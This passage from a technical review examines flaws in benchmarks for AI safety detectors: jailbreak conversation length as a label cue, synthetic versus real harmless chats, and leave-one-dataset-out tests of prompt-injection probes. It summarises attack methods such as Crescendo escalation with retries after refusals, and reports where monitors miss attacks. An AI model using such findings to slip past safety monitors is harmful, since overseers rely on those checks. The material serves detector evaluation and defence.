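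- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels of chatbot answers and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance. The researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so the sample was probably harder than a typical one.
- In *Safer or Luckier?*, apologetic wording alone changed judges' preferences between answers by up to 98%.

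### Repairing the corpus

Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend several precautions for using the current version. Testers can mask the repeated domains and amounts, and replace names, companies and addresses with placeholders that preserve the relationships, so that a detector can still distinguish contacts from outsiders. They can also keep all records from the same world on one side of the split, a method that the section on testing and repair covers more generally.

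Each precaution removes only some of the cues. Anonymising the users leaves the injections at steps 2 to 4, and keeping worlds apart leaves "compliance review" in place. To test whether a detector recognises hijacked behaviour, a tester would need to combine the precautions and also control for the position of the injections.

For the next version, Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to create one pool of worlds per domain before any job starts. They also want to use several generator models and draw domains and amounts at random from large lists. New hard negatives would include legitimate requests to send data to outside addresses. These are needed because an outside recipient now appears in more than half of the attacks but only about a tenth of the hard negatives.

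They also plan longer records, with the injection at a random step. Random placement alone would not remove the cue, because the patterns need different numbers of steps after the injection. A delayed execution needs at least three, a partial hijack two, and a full hijack or failed attack only one. An injection in the second-to-last step would rule out a delayed execution or a partial hijack. The makers could avoid this by using the same distribution of positions for every pattern, limited to the range that all the patterns allow.

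A different construction method would prevent some of these problems. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built safe and unsafe versions of agent records from the same scenario outline. In the unsafe version the agent fails, and in the safe one the danger is absent or the agent handles it correctly. If both versions keep the same user and task, those details can't reveal the label. Five reviewers then took part in an audit of all 1,000 records, which changed the labels of five records.

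Pairing does not guarantee that the two versions use similar language. Schwarz's paired requests still differed enough in vocabulary that a word counter could be trained to separate them. A low score from a model that has not trained on a benchmark is not evidence that the benchmark is free of artifacts, because the model has had no chance to learn its particular ones. This applies to the ATBench results from Li and colleagues, in which the best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of only 76.7%.

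## Multi-turn jailbreaks: conversation length and unrealistic harmless chats

AgentDrift's generator largely fixed where each attack began. In a *multi-turn jailbreak*, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. A program usually determines when the attack ends, which can also reveal the label.

### Where attacks and harmless chats come from

Language models write much of the multi-turn attack data. In Crescendo, a common method, an attacker model opens with an innocent question and asks for a little more each turn, building on the target model's last answer. A judge model scores how fully each answer achieves the harmful goal. The attack stops at the first answer that scores above a threshold or when the attacker runs out of turns. If the target refuses, the attacker may delete the last exchange and try again, and the final record omits the deleted exchange.

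This stopping rule makes an attack's length depend on its outcome, because successful attacks end early and failed ones run to the limit. Harmless chats have no such rule and usually come from other sources. *TRACE* (2026), for example, takes 4,000 attack conversations from five automated attack methods and 2,400 ordinary conversations from four existing collections. If a benchmark's makers keep only successful attacks, the attacks may be shorter than the harmless chats. If they also keep failed attacks, many attacks will have the maximum length.

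For *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) extracted sentences from single-turn jailbreaks and combined them into 579 attack conversations, after sorting them into four categories that the detector's own patterns cover. The harmless class was almost entirely real chats. The detector caught 90.8% of all the attacks, but none in two outside datasets whose attackers use innocent-sounding language. Corll treats those datasets as out of scope, so the 90.8% applies only to attacks with the kind of phrasing that the patterns cover.

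### PsychoPass and the length of an attack

In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how much a stopping rule can inflate a score. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, each with a limit of eight turns (a turn is one user message and one reply), and 69.6% succeeded. The classifier had to separate successful attacks from failed ones, so the data contained no harmless chats.

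They turned each message into an embedding, vᵢ, and treated the conversation as a path through the embedding space. One feature was the length of that path,

L = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖v_N − v_(N−1)‖,

where N is the number of messages. Others described the path's shape, such as the distance between its ends and how evenly it moved. The hope was that an attack would leave a recognisable path before any single message looked dangerous.

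Two simple classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because the classifiers relied on path length instead. Every failed attack lasted eight turns, while the successful ones averaged 3.3.

Ozmen and Majumdar don't report a classifier that uses only the number of turns, but their counts imply that it would have an AUROC of at least about 0.94. About 5,240 attacks succeeded, and about 640 of those lasted six turns or more. Even if all 640 had lasted eight turns and tied with the failures, the AUROC would be 1 − ½ × 640/5,240, or about 0.94. Their statistical model implies an AUROC of about 0.99.

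To remove conversation length as a cue, they kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. They then shortened these further to see how early they could predict the outcome.

| Data | Conversations | Successful | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length, with or without turn count as a feature | 7,525 | 69.6% | 0.991 |
| Turn count only (estimated from the published counts) | 7,525 | 69.6% | At least 0.94 |
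| First six turns | 2,926 | 21.9% | 0.65–0.70 |
| First five turns | 2,926 | 21.9% | 0.66–0.67 |
| First two turns | 2,926 | 21.9% | 0.59–0.61 |

The five-turn result is a better test of prediction than the six-turn one because none of these attacks had succeeded by turn five, whereas the six-turn extract includes the harmful answer from any attack that succeeded on turn six. Some signal therefore remains at five turns, but it is weak. On six turns, F1 was 0.40 to 0.44, compared with 0.36 for a rule that predicts success for every conversation.

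The correction also removed nearly nine in ten successful attacks from the test. The lower scores therefore reflect only the slow successes, which may resemble failures more closely. Ozmen and Majumdar calculate that length accounts for 95.1% of the squared separation between the classes. They derive this figure from the AUROCs before and after the correction, assuming the features are normally distributed, so it restates the drop and isn't independent evidence that length explains it.

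Some of the remaining signal may also come from the target's style rather than the attacker's path. Attack success rates ranged from 48% to 81% across the four targets, so a classifier could beat chance by recognising which target was responding. Scoring each target separately would test this.

A live monitor couldn't use the length cue anyway, because a conversation's final length isn't known until it ends. After three turns, a conversation that is about to end has the same length as one that will continue.

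### How sums and maxima inherit length

Removing the turn count is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a successful attack lasts three turns and a failed one lasts eight. Each turn's score is drawn from the same normal distribution, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, so the scores themselves contain no information about the outcome. The distance between the start and end of every conversation is 2.

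| Feature | Typical value, success | Typical value, failure | Chance that the failure has the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3 | 8 | Almost 100% |
| Average score | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Highest score | 1.25 | 1.43 | 73% |
| Start-to-end distance divided by turns | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0% |

The sum separates the classes almost perfectly because a failure has five more scores to add. The highest score also depends on the number of scores, but less strongly. All 11 scores are equally likely to be the largest, and eight of them belong to the failure, so the failure has the higher maximum with probability 8/11.

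Dividing by the number of turns removes the length cue from the sum but adds one to the distance, which did not depend on length before. Even the average can still reveal length, because it varies more over three turns than over eight, and a flexible classifier could use that difference.

Detector designers still have a reason to accumulate evidence across turns. Corll points out that if every turn gets the same score, a weighted average equals that score no matter how long the conversation is. A detector that relies on the average therefore can't treat 20 mildly suspicious turns as worse than one.

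Taking the maximum score across turns makes long harmless chats more likely to be flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns, and these errors are independent, it will flag 14% of harmless three-turn chats and 34% of harmless eight-turn chats.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that one probe, which took maxima over tokens, flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of very long ones. The long prompts also contained whole code repositories, so length wasn't the only difference. The design they selected, which takes the maximum of averages over short windows, flagged only 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.23% of the very long ones.

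### Synthetic chats against real ones

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of harmless chats matters. They adapted GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes a gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply. It then measures how closely the gradient's direction matches that of the average gradient for known unsafe prompts.

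For conversations, they scored each run of up to three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user messages together as one text. Neither method gave the detector any of the model's replies.

Sheta and colleagues compared 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks with two sets of harmless conversations. The first set was synthetic, with 183 polished chats written by Gemini 2.5 Pro about subjects such as cooking and travel, most of them only two turns long. The second set had 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, sampled to match the lengths of the attacks. For each scoring method, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the synthetic set and applied it unchanged to WildChat.

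| Scoring method | Harmless chats | AUROC | Harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest three-message window | Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Highest three-message window | WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% |
| All user messages together | Synthetic | 0.98 | 15.3% |
| All user messages together | WildChat | 0.74 | 90.7% |

A filter that blocks nine in ten real conversations is useless. This is partly because of how the threshold was set. Attacks made up three quarters of the synthetic test, and with so few harmless chats, the false positives from a low threshold reduce F1 only slightly. But the same threshold flagged ten times as large a share of WildChat as of the synthetic harmless chats, and that gap comes from differences between the two sets of harmless chats.

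Changing the threshold only partly solves the problem. With a threshold that flagged 10% of WildChat, the three-message version caught 40% of the attacks. Scoring each message separately worked best, with an AUROC of 0.81, and caught 51%.

### Were the synthetic chats too easy, or the real ones harder?

The synthetic chats were easy in at least two ways, both of which Sheta and colleagues acknowledge. They avoided heated or sensitive subjects, and most had only two turns, which gave the detector few chances to give a high score. Taking the maximum score across turns can't explain the whole gap, because scoring all the messages together, which produces a single score, showed a similar drop. But length could still matter, since longer conversations also have longer combined text.

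A manual check of the WildChat sample found jailbreak templates and other adversarial-looking text among the supposedly harmless conversations. Sheta and colleagues kept these conversations as part of real traffic, so some of the "false alarms" may be correct detections.

A rough calculation suggests that mislabelling is not the main cause. If the mislabelled chats scored like the human-written attacks and all the others scored like the synthetic chats, about 46% of the sample would have to be mislabelled attacks to lower the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.76.

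Testing detectors on single prompts removes conversation length as a factor. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe and four other detectors on four language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, an instruction dataset, and then applied it to real users' prompts. In 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, the detector flagged more than 5% of WildChat prompts. GradSafe flagged between 10% and 29%, depending on the model. Removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed the results little.

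People wrote the Dolly prompts, so curated text can differ from real text even when no language model wrote it. The real prompts were also harder to separate from attacks at a low false-positive rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real prompts from another collection, GradSafe's average detection rate across 12 kinds of attack fell from 86% to 65% on Llama 3 and from 75% to 35% on Mistral.

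Real traffic is probably harder for this kind of detector, and the short, bland synthetic chats probably also exaggerated the difference. The published results don't show how much each factor contributed. A researcher could find out by generating synthetic chats with the same lengths as the WildChat sample and having people check the WildChat labels. If the AUROC stayed near 0.98 with the longer synthetic chats, length would not be an important cause.

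Matching has to be repeated for every type of attack. Sheta and colleagues also tested 149 successful Crescendo attacks against the same WildChat sample, and the three-message version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.31. They suggest four reasons, including the attacks' neutral phrasing and the fact that the detector isn't given the model's replies, where the harmful content usually appears. But these attacks had a median of three user turns, while 63% of the WildChat chats had at least four, because that sample was matched in length to the human-written attacks. The extra turns gave the harmless chats more chances to score high, so length may have pushed the AUROC further below 0.5.

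Another 51 Crescendo runs crashed, and their records contained only the original harmful goal as a single message. Including them would have raised the AUROC for single-message scoring from 0.50 to 0.59, because a blunt request is easier to detect. Sheta and colleagues left these runs out of their main results.

*SafeDream* (2026) pairs every attack with a harmless conversation that GPT-4o writes on the same topic with a similar number of turns. Three classifiers check each turn, and GPT-4o rewrites any conversation that one of them flags. The two classes may still differ in style because a different system wrote the attacks, so *SafeDream* goes too far in concluding that only the gradual erosion of safety distinguishes them. The check also removes harmless chats that look suspicious, the kind of filtering Gardner and colleagues warn about.

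Kramár and colleagues generated security conversations that imitate multi-turn attacks but never become malicious. Their selected probe flagged 11.5% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

### A benchmark from many sources

Larger benchmarks combine many collections, which makes length and realism harder to control. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on 14,038 conversations, 8,182 safe and 5,856 jailbreaks. Each source in the published breakdown supplies only safe conversations or only jailbreaks, and several sources have a narrow range of lengths, measured in turns, where a turn is a single message.

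| Source | Class | Conversations | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign follow-ups | Safe | 390 | 4 |
| OASST2 | Safe | 262 | 4–6 |
| UltraChat | Safe | 2,937 | 4–14 |
| WildChat | Safe | 2,800 | 4–86 |
| Red Queen | Jailbreak | 802 | 5–7 |
| Synthetic escalation | Jailbreak | 465 | 9–20 |
| Long sudden insertion | Jailbreak | 268 | 19–31 |

With this composition, a detector could rely on length or the style of a source instead of harmful intent. Authorship is another possible cue, since the makers generated about 55% of the jailbreaks for the benchmark but only about 15% of the safe conversations. The detector's training data also drew safe conversations from UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2, so a source cue learned in training could help it on the test.

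Hu and colleagues added 278 harmless conversations to control for length, along with several other kinds of hard negative. They also removed test conversations that shared openings or endings with the training data. The length ranges of many sources overlap, so length may be a poor guide to the label overall.

Nobody appears to have measured how well length or source alone predicts the labels, so there is no evidence that the benchmark has this fault. The detector's F1 of 0.939 doesn't settle the question. A simpler version that averages the turns and ignores their order reached an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full detector, but that doesn't settle it either, because an average can capture either harmful content or a source's style.

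Hu and colleagues also found that their detector gave more weight to later turns in jailbreaks than in safe conversations, which they interpret as the detector having learned to detect escalation. A difference in length between the two classes could produce the same pattern, and they required only that each conversation have at least four turns. If a larger share of jailbreaks than safe conversations had a fourteenth turn, the average weight on that turn would be higher for jailbreaks even if the detector treated both classes alike. Repeating the analysis on jailbreaks and safe conversations of equal length would separate the two explanations.

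## Eighteen prompt-attack datasets and the test of leaving one out

When a benchmark combines datasets that contain only attacks with datasets that contain only harmless prompts, a detector can infer a prompt's label from its source. To measure how much this pooling can inflate a score, Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, trained probes on a set of public datasets and tested them on one left out of training.

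### What the source alone gives away

Fomin's collection has 18 datasets and about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to make a model reveal a secret password. One small dataset, Gandalf, shares its system prompt with the larger Mosscap, so Fomin merged the two for most tests, leaving 17 datasets.

| Kind of source | Datasets | Samples |
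|---|---|---|
| Only malicious | AdvBench, HarmBench, InjecAgent, LLMail, Mosscap, Yanismiraoui | 23,120 |
| Only harmless | 10k Prompts, Dolly, Enron, OpenOrca, SoftAge | 40,922 |
| Mixed | BIPIA, deepset, Jayavibhav, Qualifire, SafeGuard, WildJailbreak | 40,992 |

Some of the mixed datasets are also imbalanced. BIPIA, which contains injections hidden in emails, tables and code, is 95% malicious, and WildJailbreak is about 90%.

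Based on the published counts, a classifier using only each sample's source, and always predicting that source's more common class, would label about 90% of the samples correctly. Ranking the samples by the share of attacks in their source would give an AUROC of about 0.97.

A probe can detect which dataset a sample came from, even when the dataset's name isn't part of its input. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and it was right for 89.1% of samples. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, explained below, it was right for 96.6%. Always guessing BIPIA, the largest dataset, would be right for about 14%.

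This accuracy shows that a probe could use the shortcut, but not that a probe trained to find attacks does. Business emails and general-knowledge questions differ in subject, so any useful representation will separate Enron from Dolly. The probes also learned more than how to identify the source. Half of the Jayavibhav samples are malicious, so knowing the source doesn't help to classify them, yet a probe classified 94.5% of that dataset's official test samples correctly.

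### Two ways to divide the same data

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the samples together and divides them into five parts. A classifier trains on four parts and is scored on the fifth, and the process repeats until every part has served as the test set. *Leave-one-dataset-out* (LODO) evaluation instead splits the samples by dataset. For each dataset Dᵢ, the researcher trains a classifier on all the other datasets and tests it on Dᵢ.

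| | Cross-validation | LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Held out each time | A random fifth of all samples | One whole dataset |
| Test source also in the training data? | Yes | No |
| Classifiers trained on Fomin's data | 5 | 17 |
| Value of a cue that identifies the test source | Predicts the label | None, or misleading |

The format of an email can mislead a classifier. Every email in LLMail contains an attack, while Enron consists of ordinary business emails. Under cross-validation, a classifier trains on both and can learn to tell them apart by their layout. If Enron is left out, most of the emails remaining in the training data contain attacks, so the classifier may learn to associate email itself with attacks. In Fomin's tests, accuracy on Enron was 99.2% when the training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% when it did not.

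Fomin acknowledges that researchers already used this kind of test to study how models perform in new domains. Fomin's contribution was to apply it to whole datasets of prompt attacks and measure the difference.

### The drop on unfamiliar datasets

The main probes were logistic regressions on activations from the end of the user's message. For all four language models, the probes scored above 0.99 under cross-validation and much lower under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing.

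| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Published gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two rounded scores for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points. Fomin chose the layer for some models by its LODO accuracy. This slightly inflates the LODO scores, so the true gaps may be a little larger.

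Six datasets have official test sets, so accuracy on a familiar source can be compared directly with accuracy on an unfamiliar one. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and the deepset test has only 116 samples, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap, points |
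|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Results varied just as much between datasets of the same kind. The probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Recall also varied between models. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in the replies of software tools, it was 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and 0% with the smallest Qwen model. An average LODO score is therefore a poor predictor of performance on any particular new source.

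Part of the loss comes from the alarm threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold was 0.01 for BIPIA and 0.73 for Jayavibhav. On BIPIA, F1 was 17 points lower at 0.5 than at the best threshold.

The AUROC figures in the first table have a related weakness. They pool the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.4 from one may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports a clear case from a later LODO test, in which one probe's AUROC averaged 0.844 within individual datasets but was only 0.747 on the pooled scores.

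Scores computed within a single mixed dataset avoid both problems. In Fomin's study, they ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA. The probe therefore also ranked the BIPIA samples poorly, which changing the threshold would not fix.

### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used *sparse autoencoders* to find out what the probes had learned. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, it turns 4,096 activation values into 131,072 *features*, of which about 47 are active on an average token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, which they can identify by reading the texts that activate it most.

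A linear classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin's *retention score* measures how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing:

r = min over held-out datasets of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets).

A score near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its score is below 0.5.

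In an invented example with three datasets, A, B and C, the layout feature has a full weight of 2.0. Its weight is 1.9 without A, 2.2 without B and 0.3 without C. Dividing each of these by the full weight gives 0.95, 1.10 and 0.15, and the retention score is the smallest ratio, 0.15.

| Feature (invented) | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to ignore the rules | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
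| Page layout used only in C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Password theft, attempted only in C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

A low score means only that a feature depends on one dataset, so someone still has to judge whether it is an artifact. Attempts to steal a password, in the last row, are a real sign of an attack, but if only one dataset contains them, the feature loses its weight when that dataset is left out. The score can also miss artifacts, because a stock phrase that several attack datasets share would keep its weight and pass as a stable feature.

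Among the 50 features with the largest weights, Fomin flagged 14 (28%) for Llama 3.1 8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma 3 27B. For Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. It also rises from 25% of the top 20 features to 43% of the top 200. These percentages are useful for comparing models under the same settings, but they are not a natural measure of how much of a classifier is spurious.

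A simpler audit that only compared activation rates would have missed some of the flagged features. Six of the 14 flagged in Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious samples as on harmless ones, so they looked like good evidence of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. The count of six also depends on the chosen threshold, since only one feature reaches a ratio of 2.

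### Removing the flagged features

To test whether the flagged features caused the poor results on new datasets, Fomin removed all 14 and retested. The average AUROC across the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, with a gain of 2.8 points on deepset and a loss of 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin concludes that other features carry the same information and does not claim that the flagged features caused the poor results.

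Both of those averages are LODO scores, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a shortcut widens the gap mainly by raising the cross-validation score. Under cross-validation, the dataset that the shortcut identifies is in the training data. Under LODO, a feature that identifies the missing dataset has already lost most of its weight, so deleting it changes little. Repeating the deletion under cross-validation would show whether the 14 features inflate that score. If other features carry the same information, that score would also barely change.

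Fomin did not include a bag-of-words model among the baselines. Word counts performed as well as probes on familiar data in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so it would be useful to know whether a bag-of-words model loses more performance than probes do under LODO.

### Lost shortcuts or new attacks

Holding out a dataset removes its attacks from training as well as its surface cues. Mosscap, including Gandalf, is the only source of password-extraction attempts, so a probe trained without it gets no examples of that kind of attack. Some of the 20-point drop on Mosscap may reflect the ordinary difficulty of generalizing to a new kind of attack.

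The loss also appears on datasets that contain both classes. Fomin compared the two evaluation methods on five of these mixed datasets, leaving out BIPIA because it is almost entirely malicious, and found an average gap of 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. But the classifiers still trained mostly on single-class sources, and the mixed datasets also contain new attacks, so this result doesn't separate the two causes.

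Fomin also reports 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. The main probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly, so its gap there can't exceed 36.9 points, and an average can't be larger than the largest gap. The figure probably comes from a different configuration.

Another of Fomin's tests left out a whole category of attack at a time. With both AdvBench and HarmBench left out of training, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so each dataset had helped the probe with the other. Accuracy hardly changed for injections hidden in content (62.3% to 61.6%) or for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%), so training on other datasets in the same category had barely helped the probe with these attacks. This suggests that the category of attack often matters less than other differences between datasets, which could be in wording and format or in the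 details of the attacks.

Later experiments have varied one of these factors at a time. *BASIS* (2026) kept the benchmark the same and changed the type of injection. A probe trained on one of six types usually had a log-loss of 0.15 to 0.27 on the others, where lower is better and a coin flip would score 0.69. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes. The probe did only slightly worse on new types of attack, but the six types were fairly similar. They included an order to ignore earlier instructions and a faked completion of the user's task.

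*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) separates the effect of an attack's text from the effect of its surroundings. PIGuard, a publicly released injection detector, had trained on 1,116 full inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. Liu found that its training data contained exact copies of 71 of the 125 attack strings in BIPIA's training half and none from the test half. When set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA injections with attacks from both halves and 95.1% with attacks from the test half only. Detection therefore fell by only 2.8 percentage points when the attack text was new but the setting was familiar.

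PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the output of simulated customer-service tools. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on an attack did not help when it appeared in a new context. The test covered one detector and only nine new attacks, but both results suggest that the form of the input mattered more than the attack text.

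*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests for cues more directly by scoring each attacked conversation against a clean twin. Across six models, the probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 in the standard evaluation to 0.87 against the twins. This test used applications from the probes' training data, so unfamiliar applications can't explain the fall. The probes had evidently relied on parts of the conversation that the attacked version and its twin share.

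### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tried seven methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its training data, six on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Gemma.

| Method | What it does | Change in LODO accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains against a second classifier that tries to name the source | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes 16 directions that identify the source | −1.75 |
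| Weighting by 1/size | Gives samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by 1/√size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless samples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting flagged features (Gemma) | Sets 22 features to zero | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap. The class-balancing result is unsurprising because the original probe already used balanced classes. Adversarial training had unstable effects, including a gain of 13 points on BIPIA and a loss of 9 on Mosscap. Fomin did not search every setting and acknowledges that a better one may exist.

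The most informative failure is the subspace projection. Fomin first trained a classifier to name the source and extracted the 16 directions in activation space that were most useful to it. If the columns of a matrix V hold these directions, the projection replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − VVᵀh,

which deletes everything that h contains along them. The attack probe then trains on h′. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss of 1.75 points was not simply the cost of having fewer dimensions.

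The average change was small, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The deleted directions also contained 9.2% of the norm of the attack probe's weights, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin takes this overlap as a sign that information about the source and about danger partly share the same directions, but not as proof that one depends on the other.

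The overlap plausibly arises because LLMail and BIPIA differ from the other sources partly in containing documents with instructions inside them. A probe needs that same information to recognise the injections in InjecAgent, so deleting it because it identifies a source also deletes evidence of an attack. A classifier can't learn from the training data which part to keep, because the collection has almost no harmless examples in the same form.

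New data may therefore work better than new training methods. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, training probes with matched harmless conversations raised their median AUROC against the clean twins from 0.87 to 0.98 in familiar applications.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed the example prompts that some detectors use as a reference. Changes that improved coverage of one family of attacks could reduce coverage of others. They recommend reporting detection for each family at a fixed, low false-positive rate, because a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the attacks in one family.

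### LODO in later work

David and colleagues repeated the test with 29 datasets, 168,440 samples and five probe designs. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 under cross-validation. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, each of the five designs had an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the linear probe's recall fell from 97.4% to an average of 38.9%.

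The choice of held-out dataset mattered far more than the design of the probe. Overall accuracy ranged only from 77.5% to 82.1% across the five designs. But on APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools, every design wrongly flagged at least 97% of the samples. David and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the probes' scores on unfamiliar data. The probes may also have learned to associate tool use with attacks, because the collection contains many attacks on agents that use tools.

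In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use LODO as one of several checks on a commercial detector, applying it across 16 benchmarks. They also test whether the detector's score rises with the length of the text. The detector scored far below its average on a role-play dataset when they left that dataset out. Their random-label check is less useful because it compares existing predictions with shuffled labels. Any detector would score at chance on that, whether or not its training data had leaked into the test. Retraining on shuffled labels, which they say their software also supports, would test for leakage.

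*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) treats the gap between training data and held-out attack settings as a proxy for reliance on shortcuts, and reports that the gap narrows as the training set grows. This proxy is ambiguous in the same way as Fomin's gap, because more data could weaken a shortcut or just expose the probe to a wider range of attacks.

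A better leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score does not prove that a probe detects harm, either. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction to classify the input, then reads the model's activations. The instruction made the classes easier to separate across datasets, even when it named meaningless categories. The paper therefore does not claim that its probe reads true harmfulness. It also stresses Fomin's finding that the flagged features do not account for the gap, which is easy to overlook when later work cites the 28% figure.

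LODO also depends on which sources are available. Fomin warns that it will underestimate the problem if the datasets share a method of construction, because a cue common to all of them stays in the training data whichever one is held out. Duplicates have a similar effect, since one copy can stay in training when the other is held out. About 10.5% of Fomin's samples had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts. If one dataset supplies most of the attacks, holding it out removes most of them from training. This would happen with PIDS-Bench, where Shire and Kim took 8,423 of 9,225 externally sourced attacks from a single dataset.

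Two studies examine what happens when a detector is used on data from a new source. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the thresholds of three released detectors on one dataset, then tested the detectors on others with the same thresholds. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but in every case the detectors gave the missed attacks an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks. A somewhat lower threshold would not have caught most of them.

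*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the source signal to detect new attack methods. Its monitor compares a stream of attack prompts with each known method and raises an alarm when none fits. One version detected 45.8% of unseen methods and another 64.8%. Adding either version to an existing detector stopped a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

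A developer can add training data to improve a detector before release, but choosing the data by its similarity to the target data may not work. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) reused the 18 datasets to test ways of predicting which of six candidates would most improve a probe's accuracy on a held-out dataset. The similarity of average activations was almost unrelated to the benefit (rank correlation 0.03). It worked better to ask the model whether each prompt was malicious and then compare activations. The best method that covered all 50 trials picked the most useful dataset in 31 of them, compared with about eight expected by chance. LeVi and colleagues selected that method on the same trials, so it may be less accurate on new datasets.

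## Removing part of the input: inference data and compliance rules

Leaving a dataset out of training removes its attacks along with its cues. An auditor can instead keep every example and remove part of each one. If a task depends on how two texts relate, a classifier that gets only one of them should do no better than always guessing the most common label. To test this, the auditor removes the same part from all training and test examples, trains a new classifier on what remains of the training examples, and checks whether it beats that guess on the test examples. This classifier is called a *partial-input baseline*. The method became widely known through work on natural language inference, and researchers now use it to audit detectors that check text against a written rule.

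### Labels from one sentence

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the question open (neutral). To build SNLI, a large and popular dataset for this task, crowd workers were given photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption.

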